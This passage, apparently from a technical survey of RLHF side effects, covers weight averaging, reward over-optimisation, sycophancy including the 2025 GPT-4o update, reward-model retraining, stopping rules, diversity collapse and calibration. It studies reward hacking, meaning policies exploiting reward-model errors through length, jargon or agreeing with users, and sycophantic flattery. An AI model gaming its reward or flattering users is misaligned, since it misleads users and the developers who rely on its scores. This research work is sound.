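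In the reported comparison, SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes, SFT with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, and SFT with general data took 4 hours 5 minutes. SFT with projection used 4.39 million input tokens, while SFT with general data used 25.21 million. Storing two reference directions for a 7-billion-parameter model also takes about 28 GB in 16-bit precision.

The protection is local and covers only the chosen abilities. In the DPO experiments, refreshing the directions every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35, while never refreshing them gave 1.50. Protecting only the helpfulness direction gave just 1.94.

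The method also removes the shared component when the gradients agree. In the earlier example with a poorly fitted SFT model, the reward and likelihood gradients had a cosine of 0.98, so this rule would reduce the rate of reward improvement to about 4% of its original value for no benefit. PCGrad would leave the gradient unchanged. The experiments used SFT and DPO, and PPO's noisier gradients could make the projection less reliable.

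### Averaging weights after training

Weight averaging leaves the training run alone and combines the models from before and after it:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{RLHF}}$$

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested this on OpenLLaMA-3B. Most of its runs used rejection sampling, which generates several answers to each prompt and fine-tunes the model on the one with the highest reward. As reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

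They compared averaging with stopping training early, penalising changes to the weights, distillation from the starting model, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. Every method reduced reward somewhat to preserve old abilities, but averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly all the others. Comparisons with the KL penalty under PPO led to a similar conclusion.

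Averaging also did better than replaying pretraining data on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much replayed data as RLHF data. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the pretraining corpus, since the replayed sample covered only about 0.01% of it. The comparison used a small model, so it doesn't show that averaging would have outperformed the mix in InstructGPT.

In the three-response example, if the logits are the weights, averaging the SFT model with the optimal policy at β = 1 gives exactly the optimal policy at β = 1/α, where α is the weight on the optimal policy. With α = 0.5, this is the policy for β = 2, which has 46% of the β = 1 policy's reward gain and 23% of its drop in likelihood. A run with a larger β would reach the same trade-off, so averaging has no additional effect on competition for probability. This suggests that any further benefit in a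 real network comes from how its layers share features.

Lin and colleagues' experiments support this explanation. Averaging only the lower layers improved both reward and benchmark scores, probably because both kinds of task use similar basic features. They therefore developed Heterogeneous Model Averaging, which gives each section of the network its own α and searches for the values that give the highest reward at a given overall level of averaging. This method improved the trade-off further, including in tests with Mistral-7B.

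Averaging takes little extra computation, since developers can build a model for any value of α from one finished training run, and the averaged model is no slower to use. Each candidate still needs testing on both preferences and old abilities. In the safety experiments above, averaging restored much of the instruction following but lowered the StrongReject score by 22 points. That comparison includes only one averaged model, and another α might have suited the developer better.

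Merging can also combine models from separate SFT and reinforcement learning runs. Yuan and colleagues keep the largest 30% of each model's weight changes, rescale them and search for the best coefficient for each set. The merged model averaged 49.3 on the six mathematics tests, slightly above the 48.2 from SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Keeping all the changes gave 49.1, so removing small conflicting changes contributed little.

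The search took 20 GPU hours, compared with 616 for a method that trained on both signals together, but the 20 hours don't include training the two original models, and SFT alone took 192. The gain was small on Llama-3.1-8B, where merging raised the score from 8.6 for reinforcement learning alone to 9.9. Using a stronger SFT model raised it to 22.6.

This search would be hard to use for preference training because it chooses coefficients by how often the merged model gives the same final answer to a question, with perplexity as a check against repeated nonsense. Two good replies to an open-ended request may have no words in common, so a developer would need human ratings or a reward model to choose the coefficients.

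## When the reward rises and quality falls

Protecting likelihood doesn't help if the reward is wrong. Training can raise the reward model's score while people like the answers less, which is called reward over-optimisation.

### Why the score fails far from its training data

If the longer answers in the training comparisons are usually the better ones, a reward model that favours length will predict people's choices well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that this stops working when the policy writes answers longer than those in the data. Extra length then keeps raising the score without adding quality. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

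These errors don't average out during training, because PPO makes a high-scoring answer more probable whether the answer is good or the reward model overrates it.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three answers whose true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is 60% acceptability and 40% an irrelevant score. Suppose the irrelevant score is 0 for the first two answers and 1 for the third, which the original policy rarely gives. The rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the optimal policies under a KL penalty are:

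| | Original policy | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the three answers | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.78, 0.13, 0.09 | 0.14, 0.00, 0.86 |
| Mean reward | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Mean acceptability | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| KL divergence from the original policy, nats | 0 | 0.32 | 3.05 |

Reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.82 on the original policy's answers, so the reward model would look reliable in a test on those answers. Mild optimisation improves the policy, but stronger optimisation moves it to the rare answer that the reward model overrates, and quality falls below its starting level.

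### Gao and colleagues' experiment

Measuring quality at many points in many runs would take very many human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy on the proxy's score and tracked the gold score. The KL penalty was zero in all but one set of runs.

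The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, the SFT model. The gain in gold score fitted this curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The slope is $a - b - b\ln d$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$, it comes at a $d$ of about 4.5, or 20 nats:

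| KL divergence, nats | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.66 | 1.11 | about 0 |

The top of the curve is fairly flat. For any positive $a$ and $b$, stopping at half the best divergence keeps 95% of the maximum gain, and continuing to twice the best divergence keeps 92%. Stopping somewhat early therefore gives up little of the gain. The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

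Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and about the same $a$, so the gold score peaked higher and later. Models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, whatever their size. Four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but four passes over the same comparisons did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller policy because it started with a higher gold score, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

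Random error in the reward model would explain only part of this pattern. If the proxy score is quality plus independent normal noise, and the noise has half the variance of quality, each extra point of proxy score brings two thirds of a point of quality on average. Quality then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

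A KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the best gold score at a given divergence. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The result is compatible with InstructGPT's poor human ratings at β = 0, because those runs had a fixed length and an earlier checkpoint might have been better. The gold model may also miss faults that a person would notice, such as incoherent text.

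The curve also depends on the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence is at most $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers. Both improvement in the gold score and over-optimisation took far more KL divergence with PPO. A KL limit chosen from a best-of-$n$ experiment would therefore probably stop PPO too soon.

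This matters for a newer result about the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as having independent, normally distributed quality. They prove that $M$ comparisons and a divergence of $K$ nats can raise average quality by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The divergence limit should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data justifies only about 2.3 more nats. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted relation explained 97% to 99% of the variation in gold score. The tests used best-of-$n$ sampling and direct reweighting of answers, so they support the logarithmic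 relation but don't give a limit in nats for PPO.

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model which overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on how the reward model's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours.

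### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty limits over-optimisation only if large gains in reward require a large divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this condition can fail when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of exceeding a value $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

Suppose that, under the reference model, the chance of an answer scoring above $t$ is $1/t^3$, and that the extreme scores are all errors. If a policy raises the total probability of answers scoring above 100 from one in a million to 1%, its mean reward rises by about 1.5, and its KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.08 nats. If it instead raises the probability of answers scoring above 10,000 from one in a trillion to 0.01%, the mean reward rises by the same amount, but the divergence is only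 0.0017 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0017 nats could raise the mean by at most 0.06.

In both cases at least 99% of the policy's answers are as good as before, so average quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that, for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Raising β can't prevent this, because the normaliser $Z$ in the closed-form optimum is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ under the reference model, which is infinite at every β when the reward is heavy-tailed.

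The penalty does work under more favourable conditions. If quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is essential, as one of Kwa and colleagues' counterexamples shows. In it, quality has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. Those errors are normally distributed with a variance of 4. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from overrated, mediocre answers, and selecting for them never raises average quality more than one standard deviation above the original mean. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the calculation gives 1, and with either limit the selection misses much better answers.

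They also tested two open reward models. The scores that Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. A search for token sequences with misleadingly high Starling scores found some, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to produce them. Using the best one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by only about 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so rarer extreme scores may exist. These results suggest that the falls in quality Gao and colleagues observed are more likely to come from dependence between error and quality than from heavy tails.

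The proof shows that, with heavy tails, bad policies with a high penalised reward exist, but PPO might never sample the extreme answers that would lead it to them. Limiting the reward to a fixed range rules out the problem, but it also hides real differences in quality beyond that range. An adaptive β that holds KL divergence at a target protects less, because the policy can still replace mild exploits with more extreme ones at the same divergence.

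Quality can also fall at a small measured divergence without any extreme scores. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model with GRPO and tested early checkpoints on 84 held-out questions:

| Step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

By the end of training, answers were 86 words longer and contained more citations and legal jargon, while accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points. If the logged divergence is an average per token, a value of 0.00725 would amount to about 2.2 nats over a 300-token answer. A team that mistook the per-token average for the total per answer could badly underestimate the drift.

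### Sycophancy

Some reward errors come from the comparisons themselves, so a larger reward model would learn them more accurately. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong, is an example. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training increases it. Let $s(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For a large β, the optimal policy changes the rate of agreement by approximately

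$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(s(y),\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Agreement therefore increases if the reward model scores agreeing answers higher on average than corrections. Suppose the reference model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correction. The optimal policy then agrees 41% of the time at β = 1 and 76% at β = 0.25. The optimal policy agrees less often if the reference model rarely gives in to the user. If the reference model agreed only 1% of the time, the optimal policy would agree about 7% of the time at β = 0.25.

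With a small β, average scores are not enough to predict whether sycophancy will increase, because a few very high-scoring answers that agree with the user can increase it even if corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the labellers. If the Bradley–Terry model fits their choices, the gap has the same sign as the average log odds that they prefer agreement to correction. That sign can differ from the majority preference. If labellers prefer agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but correction 99% of the time in the tenth, they choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall. The average log odds are still slightly negative, so the reward model scores correction higher on average.

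To measure the gap in practice, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each factual question in a set where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. Public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for about 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling made answers more sycophantic on those prompts as $n$ grew, and less sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version. The best-of-$n$ results are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the PPO result because they compare prompts with and without the reward gap.

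One possible remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level, but they did not test it in a full training run. In the example with constant scores, this penalty equals the 0.5-point gap. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement during training, and the policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors too.

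### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April and began withdrawing the update three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. According to an early statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

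The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user data. None of OpenAI's evaluations before release measured sycophancy. The company has since said it will add such tests and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

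Thumbs ratings come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes reward models more sycophantic, because when a prompt contains a mistake, a rater who shares it will tend to prefer answers that agree with it. The GPT-4o case fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, since OpenAI made several changes at once. OpenAI describes the training only as reinforcement learning, so the case is evidence about reward signals rather than about PPO.

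### Retraining the reward model

A common remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. If $a$ and $b$ stay the same and the distances of successive rounds add up to $d$, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts that splitting a run into $k$ rounds adds $b\,d \ln k$ to the final gold score. With the illustrative values, four rounds covering a total $d$ of 4.5 would raise the gain from 1.79 to about 4.3. The assumptions probably fail when a run is split into many short rounds. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), Wolf and colleagues found that retraining slows over-optimisation but each round brings a smaller gain.

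Retraining the reward model can also reinforce its errors. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses a loop in which the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data. PPO treats the reward model as fixed during each round, so its gradient leaves out the effect of current answers on later scores. In the paper's simulations, the policy at first approached the best behaviour, then drifted away as it exploited the reward model's errors. This drift was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality, and a larger reward model often reduced it.

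The correction lowers an answer's reward if the reward model overrates it and training on that answer would change its score substantially. Since true quality is unknown, a practical version compares the answer's scores before and after the reward model's latest update. If the score has just dropped from 2.0 to 1.4, the reward model was probably overrating the answer and may still be doing so.

The experiment tested the method on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 817 questions from TruthfulQA, using another language model as judge. Ignoring ties, the practical version beat ordinary retraining in 54.6% of comparisons, and a version with access to the simulated labeller's true preferences won 63.2%. Almost half of the practical version's comparisons were ties. The policy was trained to imitate the best of eight answers instead of with PPO, so PPO's results could differ.

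### Checks and stopping rules

Human ratings on held-out prompts are the most direct check, but small declines take many ratings to detect. In the illustrative curve, going from 20 to 40 nats lowers the gold score by 0.13. If the score is in nats, people would prefer the earlier checkpoint only 53.3% of the time, and it would take about 900 comparisons for that difference to exceed two standard errors. Raters also miss errors they can't recognise or that they like, as happened in the GPT-4o trial. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adding adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks.

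A second reward model is cheaper and can score every checkpoint. It is most useful if it was trained on different comparisons and started from a different language model. If the training score rises but the second score does not, this suggests that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first model. The second score must not be part of the reward, or the policy will optimise it as well. This check misses errors that both models share. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may be substantially correlated, and Shapira and colleagues found similar rates of sycophantic scoring across different reward models.

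Response length is easy to log, and Lambert lists verbose, confident-sounding answers as a typical sign of over-optimisation, along with repeated rare tokens that the reward model overrates. Comparing answers of similar length helps show whether higher ratings reflect more than a preference for longer text. But controlling length doesn't fix a bad reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose reward gave separate points for searching, citing sources and following a format. The reward stayed around 0.50 while exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, and doubling the maximum length did not help.

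For early stopping, a team can save checkpoints at roughly equal intervals of $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, such as at KL values of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 nats, and keep the one with the best independent ratings. The training reward doesn't show which checkpoint this is. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a medical training run that scored answers against written criteria. The independent score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score had risen to 72%.

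Small rating errors can greatly shift a peak predicted from early checkpoints. Dividing Gao and colleagues' curve by $d$ gives $a - b\ln d$, so two measurements are enough to estimate both constants. With the illustrative values, gains of 1.45 at 4 nats and 1.68 at 9 nats give the correct peak of 20 nats. But if rating noise raises the second gain to 1.75, an error of about 4%, the predicted peak moves to 36 nats. It is safer to continue training until the ratings stop improving and then return to an earlier checkpoint.

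Early stopping also can't remove an error that grows from the first update. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses that agree with the user, sycophancy can increase while overall quality is still improving, so the checkpoint with the best average rating may already be more sycophantic than the SFT model. Testing the SFT model and every candidate checkpoint for each known bias separately can detect this.

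## Narrower and more confident outputs

A reward model or human rater judges one response at a time, so ratings can rise even if the policy gives nearly the same response every time to a given prompt. This loss of variety, called diversity collapse, matters most when people want several ideas or when a question has more than one reasonable answer. The policy can also become overconfident, assigning its most likely answer more probability than that answer's accuracy justifies.

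### How to measure variety

Entropy, the average negative log probability of the policy's responses, is the simplest measure of variety. Its exponential is the effective number of equally likely responses. In the three-response example, this number is 2.45 for the SFT model and 1.24 for the optimal policy at β = 0.25. Mild preference training can instead increase variety. At β = 1 the number rises to 2.98, because the reward lowers the probability of an answer that was both common and bad.

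Entropy counts two paraphrases as different responses, so researchers also sample several responses to a prompt and compare their content. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used four measures:

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases | Number of different sequences of one to five tokens, relative to the number expected by chance | The same idea in new words |
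| Embedding distance | Average cosine distance between vectors that represent the responses' meaning | Whether the differences are useful or just errors |
| Logical diversity | A classifier's judgement of whether pairs of responses contradict each other | Whether a contradiction reflects two viewpoints or confusion |
| Vendi score | Effective number of dissimilar responses, from the similarities between all pairs | The same as embedding distance |

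For two responses with a similarity of 0.5, the Vendi score is about 1.75. Measures of variety can move in opposite directions. When Karouzos and colleagues asked models for stories, the distinct-phrase score rose from 0.23 before post-training to 0.80 after, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a team that logged only distinct phrases would have concluded that variety had improved.

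Measured variety also depends on which responses are compared. Kirk and Mediratta distinguish variety within a prompt, measured on several responses to the same prompt, from variety across prompts, measured on one response to each of many prompts. A model that repeats its answer when given the same prompt, but answers different prompts differently, has low variety within prompts and normal variety across them. If all its answers begin with the same phrase, variety across prompts falls too.

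A 2023 comparison of SFT and RLHF covered summarisation and instruction following with two base models. RLHF generalised better to new inputs, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. But it also produced much less varied outputs than SFT, both within and across prompts. The results show that better generalisation and reduced variety can occur together, but comparing finished models can't identify what caused the reduction.

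### Why a small reward gap can dominate

Even with a KL penalty, perfect training can narrow the policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, take the ratio of two responses' probabilities under the closed-form optimum, so that the normaliser cancels:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\star(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_\star(y_2 \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

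Suppose one response scores 0.1 points above another, so that about 52.5% of people would prefer it. At β = 0.02, this gap multiplies the odds of producing the higher-scoring response rather than the other by $e^5$, or about 148. If the reference model gives both the same probability, the optimal policy picks the higher-scoring one 99.3% of the time. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the odds are multiplied by more than $10^{43}$.

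Responses with equal rewards keep the same odds relative to each other as in the reference model, so lowering β doesn't help a rare good answer gain on an equally rewarded common one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure too, because they call a policy diverse only if all its high-reward answers have high probability. By that standard, a policy that favours one correct answer over another by 15 to 1 has collapsed, even if the reference model had the same odds. Equal rewards can explain why variety stays low, but not why it falls below the reference model's level.

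When the rarer of two answers scores higher, β determines which one the policy favours. In one simulation, a common answer scored 0.75 and a rarer one scored 1. The reference model's log probabilities were −4.05 and −5.95, so the formula predicts that the preference switches at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. The trained policy favoured the common answer at β = 0.15 and the rarer one at β = 0.10.

Their smallest language-model experiment suggests that the optimum is only part of the explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to write either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for both. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing only one of the numbers, in most cases 1, which the original model already favoured. The optimum would have kept the original odds, so it cannot explain the runs that settled on 2.

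Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, blame the learning process. They analyse gradient ascent on the expected reward, with one logit per outcome and very small steps, and prove that

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_j} = \pi_i A_i - \pi_j A_j$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of outcome $i$. Because the gradient multiplies each advantage by the outcome's own probability, the more common of two equally good answers gains faster.

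Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and a wrong answer 0.6, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. When gradient ascent has reduced the wrong answer's probability to 0.01, the correct answers have probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.04. Their odds have gone from 3 to 1 to 24 to 1, although both earn the same reward. The odds then change more slowly, because the advantages of both correct answers shrink as the wrong answer disappears. Sinha and colleagues are therefore right that narrowing doesn't require a reward gap, but their claim that the odds grow exponentially fails in this case.

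Their theorem also has no KL penalty. With β = 0.02, the odds in this example would return to 3 to 1 at the optimum, but training could take a long time to get there. At the probabilities just given, the penalty puts the reward for the rarer correct answer only 0.04 points above the reward for the common one, and the next update still widens the gap between their probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the policy at the optimum, and Sinha and colleagues describe the path towards it. A run that stops early can be narrower than its own optimum.

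A real network may also be unable to represent the optimal policy, which would be both varied and always valid. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β then favours narrow policies, though this is a qualitative prediction, not a measured effect. Suppose training can reach only two policies. One is varied, gives valid answers 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference model. The other is narrow, with 99% valid answers and a divergence of 5 nats. At β = 0.02, the penalty for the extra 3 nats is 0.06, which is more than the 0.04 gained in validity, so the varied policy scores higher. At β = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.03, so the narrow policy scores higher.

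*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the policy can't collapse, which appears to contradict all three accounts. It proves that the KL-penalised optimum gives a non-zero probability to every response that has one under the reference model. The proof is correct, but it rules out only the complete disappearance of a response. Diversity collapse depends on how often the policy produces each response, and a response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

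### Which stage does the narrowing

InstructGPT provides early evidence about the separate stages. Ouyang and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences and calculated the entropy of that choice in bits, so a model with no preference would score 1.

| 175-billion-parameter model | Entropy, bits | Equivalent split between the two sentences |
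|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.410 | 92% to 8% |
| SFT | 0.241 | 96% to 4% |
| PPO | 0.326 | 94% to 6% |
| PPO-ptx | 0.413 | 92% to 8% |

The SFT model has the lowest entropy, but PPO started from a different model with less SFT, so the table doesn't show that PPO restored any variety. The test also uses fixed sentences, and a pretraining mix trains the policy on ordinary sentences like these, so it could restore their entropy while replies to users stayed narrow. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* similarly distinguishes the variety of a model's token predictions from that of its complete outputs, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently.

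Karouzos and colleagues measured complete outputs. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers released a checkpoint after every training stage. The Think version learned from the reasoning of two teacher models, while the Instruct version used a broader mix of sources. Both then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. In a third version, RL-Zero, reinforcement learning started directly from the pretrained model. The table shows changes in embedding distance as a percentage of the pretrained model's value:

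| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7 | 93% |

The same sequence of methods narrowed the two models at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the SFT data, since two related teachers write similar answers and leave DPO little variety to remove. Despite the different data, both models kept about a third of the original variety. Their shared history may explain this similarity, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think model's SFT checkpoint.

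The small loss in RL-Zero is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless. Its variants scored 50% to 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the pretrained model and 93% for Think, so training had changed their accuracy little as well. RL-Zero also used checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so the result may not hold for preference rewards.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, found that SFT, RLHF and DPO can all cause narrowing if the training signal favours one side. They trained models to prefer one side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours individual choice and one that favours the group. They applied SFT to three models, RLHF to Llama-3.1 and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini. Under all three methods, the preferred side increasingly dominated the models' answers, including on topics absent from the training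 data. With SFT, this happened within a small fraction of the first pass over the data.

The models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt told them to. In RLHF and DPO, this loss was greater with weaker regularisation. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view; few were refusals. Further training on identification alone restored much of the lost ability while mostly preserving the new default. A model can therefore have a narrow default and still be flexible, so developers should test the two separately. The RLHF runs calculated rewards exactly over the two answer options instead of sampling text, so the study shows the effect of the objective without PPO's sampling noise.

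### Confidence and calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its probabilities imply. For example, 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be right. Expected calibration error groups answers by probability, takes the difference between average probability and accuracy in each group, and averages these differences, weighted by group size.

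The best-known measurement of the effect on calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, calibration error rose from 0.007 in the pretrained model to 0.074 after post-training with PPO. The increase is clear, but it was measured on one model and one kind of question. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, reports that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF models may lose this property as their probabilities shift towards the most likely answers.

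The arithmetic that narrows outputs can also make a model overconfident. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3 on a set of questions, and nothing in the prompts shows when B is correct. If the model samples its answers, it is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Always answering A would be right 70% of the time, so a reward for correct answers favours A on average. With an average reward gap of 0.1 points and β = 0.02, A's probability rises to 99.7%. Sampled answers become more accurate, though someone who already took the model's top answer every time would gain nothing. The model's probability for A now exceeds its accuracy by about 30 percentage points.

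Likelihood training would keep A's probability at 0.7, its frequency in the data. A policy can therefore also lose calibration when reward replaces likelihood as the objective, even if the reward model makes no mistakes.

Repeated sampling can't correct an error when the model gives that error most of its probability. On TruthfulQA, Karouzos and colleagues found that the most frequent of 16 sampled answers was less accurate than the model's single most likely answer, because the samples converged on a common misconception. This happened with every model they tested, so post-training isn't the only cause.

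### When less variety is better

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two by measuring variety first among all responses and then among correct ones. The share of the loss that remained among correct responses varied widely:

| Task | Share of the loss that remained among correct responses |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
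| Mathematics | 57% to 64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Writing functions (HumanEval) | Less than 10% |

On HumanEval, almost all the narrowing came from removing wrong programs, which is what a developer wants. Even losing correct answers may do little harm. On GSM8K, taking the most frequent of 16 answers added only 0.4 percentage points to the Think model's accuracy. It added 24 points to the pretrained model's, but that brought it to about 80%, well below the 93% that Think reached with one answer. This is consistent with the finding in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that a penalty that kept more variety gave worse results in mathematics.

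*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* counts variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. According to Karouzos and colleagues' summary, preference-tuned models are more varied than others by this measure, even though their wording and sentence structure vary less. This is possible because a model that rarely writes acceptable answers has few to count. If 3 of its 16 answers are acceptable and all three differ, it offers three useful options. A tuned model with 15 acceptable answers of five kinds offers five, even though it repeats itself more.

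The argument is weaker for open-ended requests. A judge model preferred stories from Olmo's Think and Instruct versions to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time, but the embedding distance between their stories had fallen by 63%. Each story may be better while a thousand users receive much the same plot. On PRISM, which includes contested topics, Think lost 78% of its variety. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that post-training is meant to narrow outputs, since this makes good behaviour reliable. They object that the same pressure also removes legitimate alternatives, which a quality threshold can't detect if the remaining answers are all well written.

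### Testing the remedies

Raising β is the simplest remedy. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 148 at β = 0.02 but by only 2.7 at β = 0.1. However, a higher β also leaves more probability on bad answers. Raising the sampling temperature after training likewise increases the probability of poor answers along with good ones.

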